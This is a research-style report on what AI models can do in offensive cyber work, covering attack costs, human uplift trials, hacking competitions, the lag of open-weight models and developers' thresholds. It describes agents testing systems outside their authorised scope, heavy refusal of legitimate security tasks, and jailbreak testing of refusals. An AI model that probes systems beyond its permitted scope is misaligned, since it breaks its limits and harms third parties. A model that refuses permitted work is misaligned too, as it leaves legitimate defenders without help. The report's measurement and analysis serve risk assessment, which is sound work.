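Older models benefited less from large token budgets. In the tests for METR's 2025 paper, every model did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving long before reaching their limit. The comparison is rough because METR used software tasks and AISI used simulated networks. It still suggests that a budget large enough to show everything an early-2025 model could do would be too small for a current one.

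In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured the same effect in dollars. They gave models 39 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench, a public collection taken from hacking competitions, and ran each challenge three times. After the runs, they counted only the successful attempts that had cost $0.80 or less.

| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
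| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

Raising the spending limit by $1.30 increased Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 percentage points but GPT-5.5's by only 2.6, because GPT-5.5 had already solved most of the challenges at the lower limit. The models ranked in the same order at both limits, but DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, trailed GPT-5.5 by 15 points at the lower limit and by less than 8 at the higher one.

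The higher limit increased total spending on DeepSeek V4 Flash by about 61% and the number of challenges it solved by about 13%. The extra solves therefore cost roughly four and a half times as much, on average, as those under the lower limit.

Cost per solve can mislead without a success rate. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solve by a wide margin, but it solved only 9.4% of the challenges. It refused 106 of 117 attempts, and refusals cost almost nothing. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so the success rate reflects what a customer would get from the model.

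### Do the costs favour rich attackers?

Researchers disagree about whom these prices help. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) argues that well-funded attackers may gain most. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run once written, so a defender can use it on every machine. But the most capable AI does better the longer it runs, and every hour costs money. A defender may be unable to afford it for an entire network, while an attacker can spend the same budget on one promising part of that network.

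Irregular's *Offense at Scale* predicts that attackers will use difficult attacks against many more targets as costs fall. It says that most defences depend on "attacker scarcity", the assumption that skilled attackers are too few to bother with most organisations. For example, a software company with 50 employees may have escaped expert attackers only because they had more valuable targets. If AI makes the hardest parts of an attack cheap, that protection disappears. Irregular adds that AI need not run the whole operation to have this effect, as long as it speeds up the steps where attackers used to get stuck for lack of an expert.

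Irregular's argument depends on the average cost of a success, which is c/p if each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. At $100 an attempt and a 20% success rate, a success costs $500 on average. Raising the success rate to 80% at the same price per attempt reduces this to $125. Greater reliability therefore lowers the cost of a successful attack, just as cheaper tokens do. *Offense at Scale* doesn't estimate what a successful attack costs, so testing its claim requires figures from other sources.

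The prices published since then mostly support Irregular's position. According to Zorz's figures, the median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by about 60%, to $168, between GPT-6 Astra and its successor. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run on its ranges at $1.19 to about $85, depending on the model. Most criminal groups could afford any of these sums, so cost does not limit the tasks in current tests to rich attackers.

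Withers, however, is mainly concerned with attacks at the limit of what AI can do. A central part of the argument is that the outcome depends on how much the best systems gain from extra spending, and AISI's log-linear result supports this, showing gains all the way to the largest budget tested. If a well-secured target needed a thousand times as many tokens as Zero Energy, the attack would cost $168,000 at the same price per token, which a state could pay easily but a small gang could not. Nobody has published a test at anything like that budget, so there is no evidence yet that such spending would succeed where a few hundred dollars fails.

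The total cost also depends on the number of targets. Running a $168 test on each of 10,000 separate networks would cost a defender $1.68 million, while an attacker could choose ten of them and spend $1,680. But a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it everywhere at once, so this comparison understates what the defender gets for the money.

Extra spending may also help defenders less in other work. Kassianik and colleagues had models answer questions about past intrusions from security logs. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.3% with no more than $0.80 per question. A defender with a good model could therefore do this job cheaply, contrary to what Withers fears. However, investigating an intrusion is a different task from finding every weak point in a network before an attacker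 does.

Withers also concedes that the price of any given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. If that continued, an attack that costs $100,000 today would cost $100 in three years. Rich attackers would have each new capability to themselves only for a while, and the attacks that Irregular worries about would follow as prices fell. The two arguments are therefore compatible. A state might gain most from this year's best model, while the 50-person company faces more danger two years later, when that model's abilities are much cheaper.

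All these figures cover little beyond the use of the model. Kassianik and colleagues left out the cost of servers and of people's time. In the competition behind *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, one team spent 17 hours building its AI agent and another spent about 500. A team can reuse its agent, so these hours would add little to the cost of each attack in a large campaign, but for a single attack they could easily cost more than the tokens. And the $168 price is for a model with its cyber safeguards switched off.

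## Do people attack better with AI than without it?

Ranges, skill tests and time horizons measure a model working on its own. To measure uplift, researchers have to give AI to some people, withhold it from others and compare how the two groups do. Paskov and colleagues report that such studies increasingly inform decisions about releasing and governing AI. In hacking, a trial with 2025 chatbots found little clear benefit, while a smaller trial with an agent in 2026 found a large benefit.

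### How an uplift trial works

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. If participants chose for themselves, the more skilled might prefer to use AI, and the researchers would mistake their skill for an effect of the AI. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including those nobody thought to measure. The people without AI form the control group, and they get the same tasks, time and ordinary tools as everyone else. If some of them secretly use a chatbot, the gap between the groups shrinks and the researchers underestimate uplift.

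If AI helps novices a lot but professionals not at all, an average over all participants will hide the difference, so researchers often group people by skill level. They need to do this before the trial starts, because grouping people by their results would mix up their skill with the effect of the AI.

Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure. Completing the whole attack matters most, but measuring only that doesn't show how far people got before failing. Steps completed, points scored and time taken give more information. Each extra comparison also raises the chance of a false positive. With two skill tiers and three tasks, there are six comparisons, and even if AI had no effect, at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test about a quarter of the time.

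Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. Suppose each group has n people, and fractions p₁ and p₀ of them succeed with and without AI. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by luck from one trial to the next, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if this interval excludes zero. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people, which is expensive when each person must spend a day hacking.

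### RAND's trial with 157 people

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants worked on challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges formed three chains of differing difficulty, each covering a complete attack. Half the participants had AI tools, with models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result is therefore an average over models of different strengths.

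On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. In both groups, most estimates of AI's effect on chain completion were not statistically significant.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If AI lets slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their long times raise the AI group's average time, so AI could speed up every individual and still appear to make little difference.

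Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on, rather than simply making them better at every step. This is plausible, since a beginner facing an unfamiliar system often doesn't know what to try first. But if few novices reached the later questions, the trial was less likely to detect a benefit there.

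Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues found that the refusals made participants less efficient. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with their safeguards on.

### What the result can and cannot rule out

A statistically insignificant result may mean that AI made no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect one. Suppose 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and 38% of those with AI completed the task, compared with 20% of those without it. The standard error of the difference would be about 10 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from −2 to 38 points. That interval includes both zero uplift and an uplift twice as large as the one observed.

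With these numbers, a trial would detect a true uplift of 18 points only a little more than 40% of the time. Raising that to 80%, a common target, would take about 100 novices in each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would require almost 170 per group. It also advises researchers to report the size of an effect and its uncertainty, not just whether it was statistically significant. Reported that way, RAND's best estimate for novices on the easiest chain is an uplift of 18 points, but that estimate is very uncertain.

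The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is even weaker. The two estimates differ by 13 points, but the difference is more uncertain than either estimate. In the same illustration, with as many technical participants as novices, the difference would be uncertain by about 30 points either way.

The trial is better evidence against a large uplift on hard attacks than on easy ones, because so few people finished the harder chains. If two of the 78 people with AI had finished them, the confidence interval for their success rate would have an upper limit of about 9%. AI cannot have raised completion by much more than 9 percentage points, at least for people like these using those chatbots for a working day.

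A small uplift could still matter if enough people tried. If AI raised the success rate on a hard attack from 0.1% to 1%, 10,000 would-be attackers would have 100 successes instead of 10. A study with 78 people in its AI group could easily miss this tenfold increase, because almost half the time nobody in that group would succeed.

### Agents solve the same challenges

In their follow-up to the trial, Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. People in the trial had up to eight hours and usually failed the harder challenges. The agent needed less than an hour per challenge and less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it little guidance and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

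In at least one run, Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money. That run's time and cost are therefore underestimates for an untouched system, although almost anyone could still afford a somewhat higher price.

In the trial, people without expert skill mostly could not complete these attacks, even with AI. But the trial used chatbots from 2025, and the finding was out of date by the time RAND published it in May 2026. Anyone relying on it to judge what novices can do now would badly underestimate them.

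But the follow-up tested the agent without any novices, so it was not an uplift trial. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that users without any expertise can now solve the challenges. This is a reasonable inference, but a real novice might give the agent a confused goal, stop it too early or fail to get it running. The researchers concede that some non-technical people will find the installation daunting, though they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can talk people through it.

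The follow-up also used newer models and had them run commands themselves instead of advising a person who had to type them. A trial could separate the effects of these two changes by giving some novices a current model as a chatbot and others the same model as an agent. If the agent users did much better, the earlier participants were probably held back by having to carry out the advice themselves.

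### One novice with an agent

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a small study of a beginner using an AI agent. The beginner was one of the two researchers, a computer science undergraduate with about six years of experience running and engineering computer systems but none in hacking. Over almost a year, the student learned to use an agent built for security work, then attempted five challenges from an Austrian national competition. The researchers compared the results with those of 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges and answered a survey.

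The student solved four of the five challenges, two of them faster than the survey average. Another took seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8, partly because the agent could not use a standard debugging tool properly and the student had to do that part by hand. The student had not solved the remaining challenge after ten hours and 20 attempts, but only one of the four survey respondents who gave a result for it had solved it.

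Before the study, the student had not known "how and where to start". The agent helped most by laying out possible approaches and breaking the problem into steps, which resembles the onboarding effect in RAND's trial. The student also reported being able to do beginner tasks without AI afterwards. If others learn the same way, a one-day trial will miss part of the uplift.

A study of one person with no control group can't show how much of this was due to the agent. A year of practice would have helped anyone, and someone with six years in computing is not a typical beginner. The agent also mostly ran on Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, which are much weaker than current models.

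### Experienced testers with an agent

The clearest evidence that people attack better with an AI agent comes from penetration testing, in which a system's owner authorises someone to attack it and report the weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with hands-on experience and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by that experience. They then randomly chose one person in each pair to use AI. Matching reduces chance differences between small groups.

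Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical simulated network, knowing only one entry address and which systems they were allowed to test. They had to break into the outermost zone before they could reach the three internal ones. Those with AI used Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, which the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused authorised security work. Experts checked each reported weakness and scored it from one point, for minor information, to eight, for complete control of a system. The researchers also ran the agent once without a person.

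| Result | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | – |
| Confirmed weaknesses, mean | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got into the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | no |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher and found more. If AI made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand trials. RAND had nearly four times as many participants and no clear result. But a small trial is enough to detect a large effect, and a points score shows differences that a completion rate misses.

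Findings in the two most serious categories accounted for 78% of the AI group's lead in mean score. The experts rejected about a quarter of the AI group's reported findings and about a fifth of the other group's. The tokens cost roughly $7.50 a person, about 5% of each participant's fee.

Getting into the internal network probably matters more to an attacker than the number of weaknesses found, and people with AI got in more than four times as often. Once inside, the two groups did about equally well. The three people who got in without AI had findings on an average of 8.0 systems, and the 13 who got in with AI had findings on 7.8. This suggests that AI mainly helped people past the hardest barrier. However, the comparison may understate how much AI helped inside the network, because the 13 probably include people who would never have got in without it.

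Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together can go deeper than either alone. The study gives good evidence that people with AI do better than unaided testers, but little evidence about how much the human adds to the agent, because the agent was tested alone in only one run. All 20 participants began by handing the whole task to the agent, and 13 of them got in. If the agent alone had the same 65% chance of getting in, a single run would still fail about a third of the time. The agent alone also scored higher than the average person using it.

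The participants often lost control of which systems the agent tested. Fifteen people with AI tested systems outside the permitted area, compared with two without it. In a real attack, an agent that probes systems its user didn't mean to target could alert defenders, even though criminals have no permitted area.

### What hacking competitions add

Competitions involve far more people than trials do. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition in November 2025. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Hack The Box also compared teams near the top of the ranking.

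| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI relative to human | Speed, AI relative to human |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Strong teams gained most in speed, while the advantage in challenges solved was largest when weaker teams were included. Hack The Box says AI makes the top teams faster but does not replace ability. In the terms of Google DeepMind's researchers, the best teams got throughput uplift and the others got capability uplift.

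However, teams chose whether to use AI rather than being randomly assigned, and those able to set up an agent for a competition may have been more skilled or more committed to begin with. The tiers are also based on the final ranking, which AI affected. A mediocre team that AI lifted into the top 5% would count as elite, so the table does not show what happens when an elite team starts using AI.

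Some of the narrowing also comes from the arithmetic of ratios. If the best human teams solve 60% of the challenges, an AI team that solves all of them has a solve rate only 1.67 times as high. Hack The Box also averaged the ratios for individual challenges, which gives rarely solved challenges a lot of influence. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one challenge, and 4% and 0.5% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 8, which average 5, but the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about twice as high.

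The speed figures are not consistent either. Hack The Box's report says AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges. Help Net Security's article on the same competition, *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, says they were marginally slower on average. The two may use different averages, but the claim of a general speed advantage is shaky. Hack The Box's press release adds that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. The company concludes that businesses should train their staff to direct and check AI, which may be right, but it also sells such training.

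The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. But there were eight times as many human teams, so the best human team would probably have solved more even if human and AI teams were equally good on average.

*Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, comparing six years of results from picoCTF, a student competition run by Carnegie Mellon University. In 2021, 2023 and 2024, between 20% and 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge. In 2026, nearly half did. The top 50 teams in 2026 solved every challenge and tied, whereas in 2021 the first team led the fiftieth by 5,150 points.

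The university did not record who used AI, and the challenges differ from year to year. Still, Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause, and an ordinary improvement in students' skill would be unlikely to appear so abruptly. Before AI tools were common, 84% of returning participants improved their rank relative to the field, compared with 41% after 2023. The returning participants did not necessarily get worse, since anyone's relative rank falls when newcomers arrive much stronger.

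### Does AI level skill or reward it?

AI can narrow or widen the skill gap, depending on whether weaker or stronger people gain more from it. The best randomised evidence that it narrows the gap comes from *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), which studied how people work out what a compiled program does. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs, with AI help on one chosen at random. AI roughly doubled the novices' rate of comprehension, bringing it up to the experts' level, while the experts gained little. Some experts did worse because the AI reported flaws that weren't there. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) also found a modest gain among 38 novices, with the weaker performers gaining most.

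Levelling depends partly on how much room people have to improve. An expert who already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points. On harder tasks the same expert might gain much more, as the experienced testers in Yu's study did. Even in that study, AI raised the middle of the group more than the top. The median score more than quadrupled, but the highest scorer worked without AI.

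In Basque's study, people used AI as an assistant and interpreted its answers themselves. When an agent does the work, its ability can matter more than the user's. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, whoever starts it. A novice who would succeed 5% of the time alone gains 75 percentage points by using it, and a professional who would succeed 70% of the time gains 10. The 50 tied teams at picoCTF may be an example of agents bringing people of different skill to the same result, and RAND's follow-up suggests that this could already happen with attacks that most people had failed at only months earlier.

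The user can also hold an agent back. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people at a live event and found that teams handed larger parts of the work to AI as the competition went on. Fully autonomous agents, which chose their own tools, beat most of the human teams and came second overall. A novice who lets such an agent run might do better than a more confident user who keeps interrupting it.

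Skill matters again on tasks that the agent can't reliably finish. In Yu's study, two participants' agents reported that they had run out of options. One participant told the agent to keep looking, and it found a way into the internal network. The other believed the agent and stopped.

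## Who can use these capabilities, and how soon?

A novice can benefit from an agent's skill only if they have access to the agent. Researchers can measure access by who has permission to use a model, how much an attempt costs, how much the user needs to know, and how much of the model's ability remains when its safeguards are on. They can also measure the delay between the first model with a given ability and the first equally able model that anyone can download.

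Researchers now watch delay most closely of these barriers, because the others no longer apply once an open-weight model matches closed models. People can use an open-weight model without its developer's permission, and the developer cannot monitor them, ban them or take the model back.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, AISI compared two leading open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. For each open model, it found the closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

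| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The 4 to 7 month estimate fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been a leader in cyber tasks even when it was new.

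The four-month figure is better supported than the seven-month one. GLM-5.2 matched the same closed models at all four difficulty levels of the narrow tasks, and the matches did not change when AISI used more tasks and a much larger token budget. AISI treats its ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few, and one difficult step can greatly affect a comparison. In The Last Ones, for example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

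A lag in months is also different from a gap in ability. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four months behind has about 55% of the leading model's time horizon, and one seven months behind has about 36%. When progress speeds up, open models can fall further behind in ability even if their lag in months stays the same. AISI warned in July that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

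### The open models that followed

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 the same month. In a joint assessment, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts.

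Kimi K3's lag on this range depends on whether one compares peak or average performance. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, about three months earlier. On average progress, Kimi K3 was close to Opus 4.6, which was five months old and had averaged 16 steps. Peak performance would matter more to an attacker who needs only one success, although one success in ten attempts is thin evidence.

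The two institutes found a wider gap in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The test used 41 recent flaws in a browser component, and the most serious outcome was running arbitrary code. The leading closed models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports mixed results. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. The first publicly evaluated models to do so were closed models, in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, the suite built from real products. Irregular thinks open models now lack reliability and efficiency over long operations more than they lack security knowledge. If so, they are furthest behind in the consistency that scalable access requires.

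The Chinese company Z.ai released the next contender, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open models on an index of cyber ability from the research institute Epoch AI. An Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes it as similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete, working exploits on its own. Mythos Preview came out in April, only about four months before GLM-5.3.

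These two estimates may agree better than they seem to. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's result as a match with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago". They were writing in late October, so that would also be about April. AISI measures the lag up to the open model's release, while Epoch's wording suggests that it measures up to the present. A lag measured to the present grows until a better open model appears, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

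Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months on its index of general ability since January 2026. Open models therefore seem to be somewhat further behind in cyber than overall, though the two figures come from different points in the year.

The newest result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), came out on 8 December. AISI used three new ranges to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's latest model, with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Doing Life is a small company network with basic protections, and the model starts inside it. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network, and the machines are better secured. The third range is called Zero Energy. Faisal (2026) gives the details in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

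| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, attacks completed | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life, average step reached (of 23) | 20 | 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced, attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, attacks completed | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, one model could be twice as reliable as the other and still produce results like these. AISI says it can't rule out modest differences. It also did not test other skills, such as exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest.

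The two models performed about equally but differed greatly in access. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled, a version Anthropic's customers do not get. It tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and the model refused nothing. The Mythos 5 score therefore measures peak performance, while the Kimi K3.1 Pro score is much closer to what the public could obtain.

Faisal puts the lag at about four and a half months, counting to Kimi K3.1 Pro's release in October. The lag is roughly five to six months if counted to November, when Moonshot published the model's parameters. Both figures fall within the range AISI found in July. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same while the capability available to everyone has risen.

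*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training data before releasing it. Nobody outside the company can tell how much difference this made without a version trained on the full data. The model still matched June's leading closed models on these ranges.

NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). AISI's figure for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, 4 to 7 months, implies a similar date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so open-weight models would match it between January and April 2027.

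### What they cost to run

Open models are cheaper as well as easier to obtain. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token range attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. One attempt with Opus therefore costs as much as 71 with DeepSeek's model. However, these prices are per attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get far on the range.

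AISI made a fairer comparison using only the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. The comparison excludes every task that the cheaper model solved only sometimes, so the saving on difficult work could be much smaller.

Failed attempts also raise the cost of a success on the newer ranges. Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, a success costs about $140 on average on Doing Life, where three in ten attempts succeed, and $420 on the Advanced version, where one in ten does. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a more serious result at a similar order of cost. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on the Firefox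 browser for about $1,000 of computing.

Anyone can download the best open models, but most people can't run them at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory, and an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. The model uses only a small fraction of its parameters at any moment, which reduces the computation but not the storage. Most people would therefore have to pay a hosting company for access or rent servers to run the model privately, which also takes some technical skill.

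### Ability without training

The skill an attacker needs is harder to quantify. The best recent evidence is RAND's follow-up, in which an agent needed almost no guidance to solve challenges that most people had failed. In a July 2026 essay, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, security technologist Bruce Schneier considers what happens when such tools spread.

Schneier separates skill, which a person has learned, from ability, which includes what their tools can do for them. Breaking into computers once took skill. Later, people whom hackers mocked as "script kiddies" used programs that others had written, without understanding them. The number of potential attackers grew as those programs spread, and Schneier expects AI to increase that number much faster.

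In the essay, Schneier worries mainly about who these new attackers will be. Any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows how to bring down a bridge, but they rarely do so. He thinks this is because their years of training also instil a moral code. People who get the ability from a machine skip that training, and often belong to no profession whose norms might restrain them.

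The explanation is plausible, but there are others. Long training also puts off impulsive people, gives teachers time to notice dangerous ones, and leaves graduates with a career to lose. An AI system that makes training unnecessary would remove these barriers as well, so the conclusion does not depend on training making people more ethical. The comparison with medicine is loose, though, because hacking has long had skilled criminals, many of them self-taught. Schneier's argument also requires that many people would like to attack but currently can't, and the essay includes no estimate of how many.

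Schneier doubts that the big AI companies can prevent this, because open models without such controls will pass from person to person. He thinks having company models report malicious requests to the authorities would delay this by "a few months at best". The lag AISI measured supports that figure. But it contradicts his claim that smaller open models, especially working in groups, are already "just as good" as the leading closed ones, because even the largest open models are months behind on AISI's tests.

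### What developers' thresholds measure

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set thresholds of ability at which a model would require stronger protections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has compared its members' cyber thresholds and found two recurring concerns: that a model could help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that it could carry out a whole attack by itself.

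| Company | A model reaches the threshold if it can | What a test would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("Critical") | build zero-day attacks on many hardened systems unaided, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | peak performance |
| Meta ("Cyber 1") | automatically break into a corporate network protected by best practice | peak performance |
| Amazon | give a moderately skilled person "material uplift" in finding and exploiting valuable new flaws | uplift |
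| Microsoft ("Critical") | give a low-skilled person "meaningful uplift" against major flaws, or enable experts to beat hardened targets | uplift for one group, or peak performance with an expert |
| Anthropic | "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks | either |

The same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. A model that breaks into hardened networks on its own, but only when experts run it at great expense, would meet OpenAI's definition but might not help the moderately skilled person in Amazon's definition. A cheap assistant that doubles the number of competent criminals could meet Amazon's definition without coming close to OpenAI's.

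Amazon's threshold specifies a person with about an undergraduate's knowledge of attack methods, and the uplift must go beyond what other public research and tools provide. But the definition does not specify how much uplift is "material". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this word is difficult, as are "significant" and "meaningful", and says that developers must use their own judgment. Its report also does not settle how to treat uplift that is small for each attacker but large in total across many attackers, which is the usual worry about scalable access.

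In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words like "severe" with no measurable condition. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires.

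A measurable version of Amazon's threshold might be that a model raises the share of moderately skilled people who complete a specified attack by at least 20 percentage points, compared with existing tools. A trial would still need hundreds of participants to show reliably whether a model met that threshold. Companies release models every few months, so they understandably prefer tests that need no human subjects.

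### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model the company had given that rating. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

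These feats show impressive peak performance, but they do not settle whether the model met the definition. The first condition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system in detail, though it presumably had more evidence than it published. The definition avoids the vagueness of "material uplift" but does not specify how many systems count as "many".

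OpenAI released the model despite the rating, after delaying parts of its development and release for several weeks, strengthening the safeguards, and concluding that they reduced the risk of severe harm enough. GPT-6 Astra came out two days after the announcement, with different levels of access for different users. Ordinary users got a version that refuses much cyber work. A small group of testers could use the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend these to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk get a version that refuses a wider range of requests.

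A single score for "GPT-6 Astra" therefore cannot describe the capabilities available to all these people. OpenAI notes that some of its published cyber results reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. The restrictions also hinder defenders outside the programme. OpenAI expected its safety checks to slow or stop some legitimate security work.

### What a refusal rate measures

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold reduction.

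According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company builds such tests from a fixed set of prompts that other AI models wrote specifically to defeat its earlier models. This is partly why the older models do badly, so comparing them with the new model tends to exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI takes half of the prompts from a source it did not use in training, which helps to show whether the new model has learned to do more than recognise familiar prompts.

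The refusal rate also depends heavily on what people ask. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 91% of the ordinary capture-the-flag attempts in Kassianik's study, but 59% of OpenAI's adversarial prompts. Neither figure is the model's "true" refusal rate, and OpenAI says its test does not represent real traffic. A high rate isn't always good either, since a model that refused every question about security would score 100% and be useless to defenders.

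A refusal rate also does not measure how much help attackers can get, because it counts requests rather than people or completed attacks. OpenAI runs the test on the model alone, without the public product's monitoring and account restrictions, so an attacker using that product faces more obstacles than the figure reflects.

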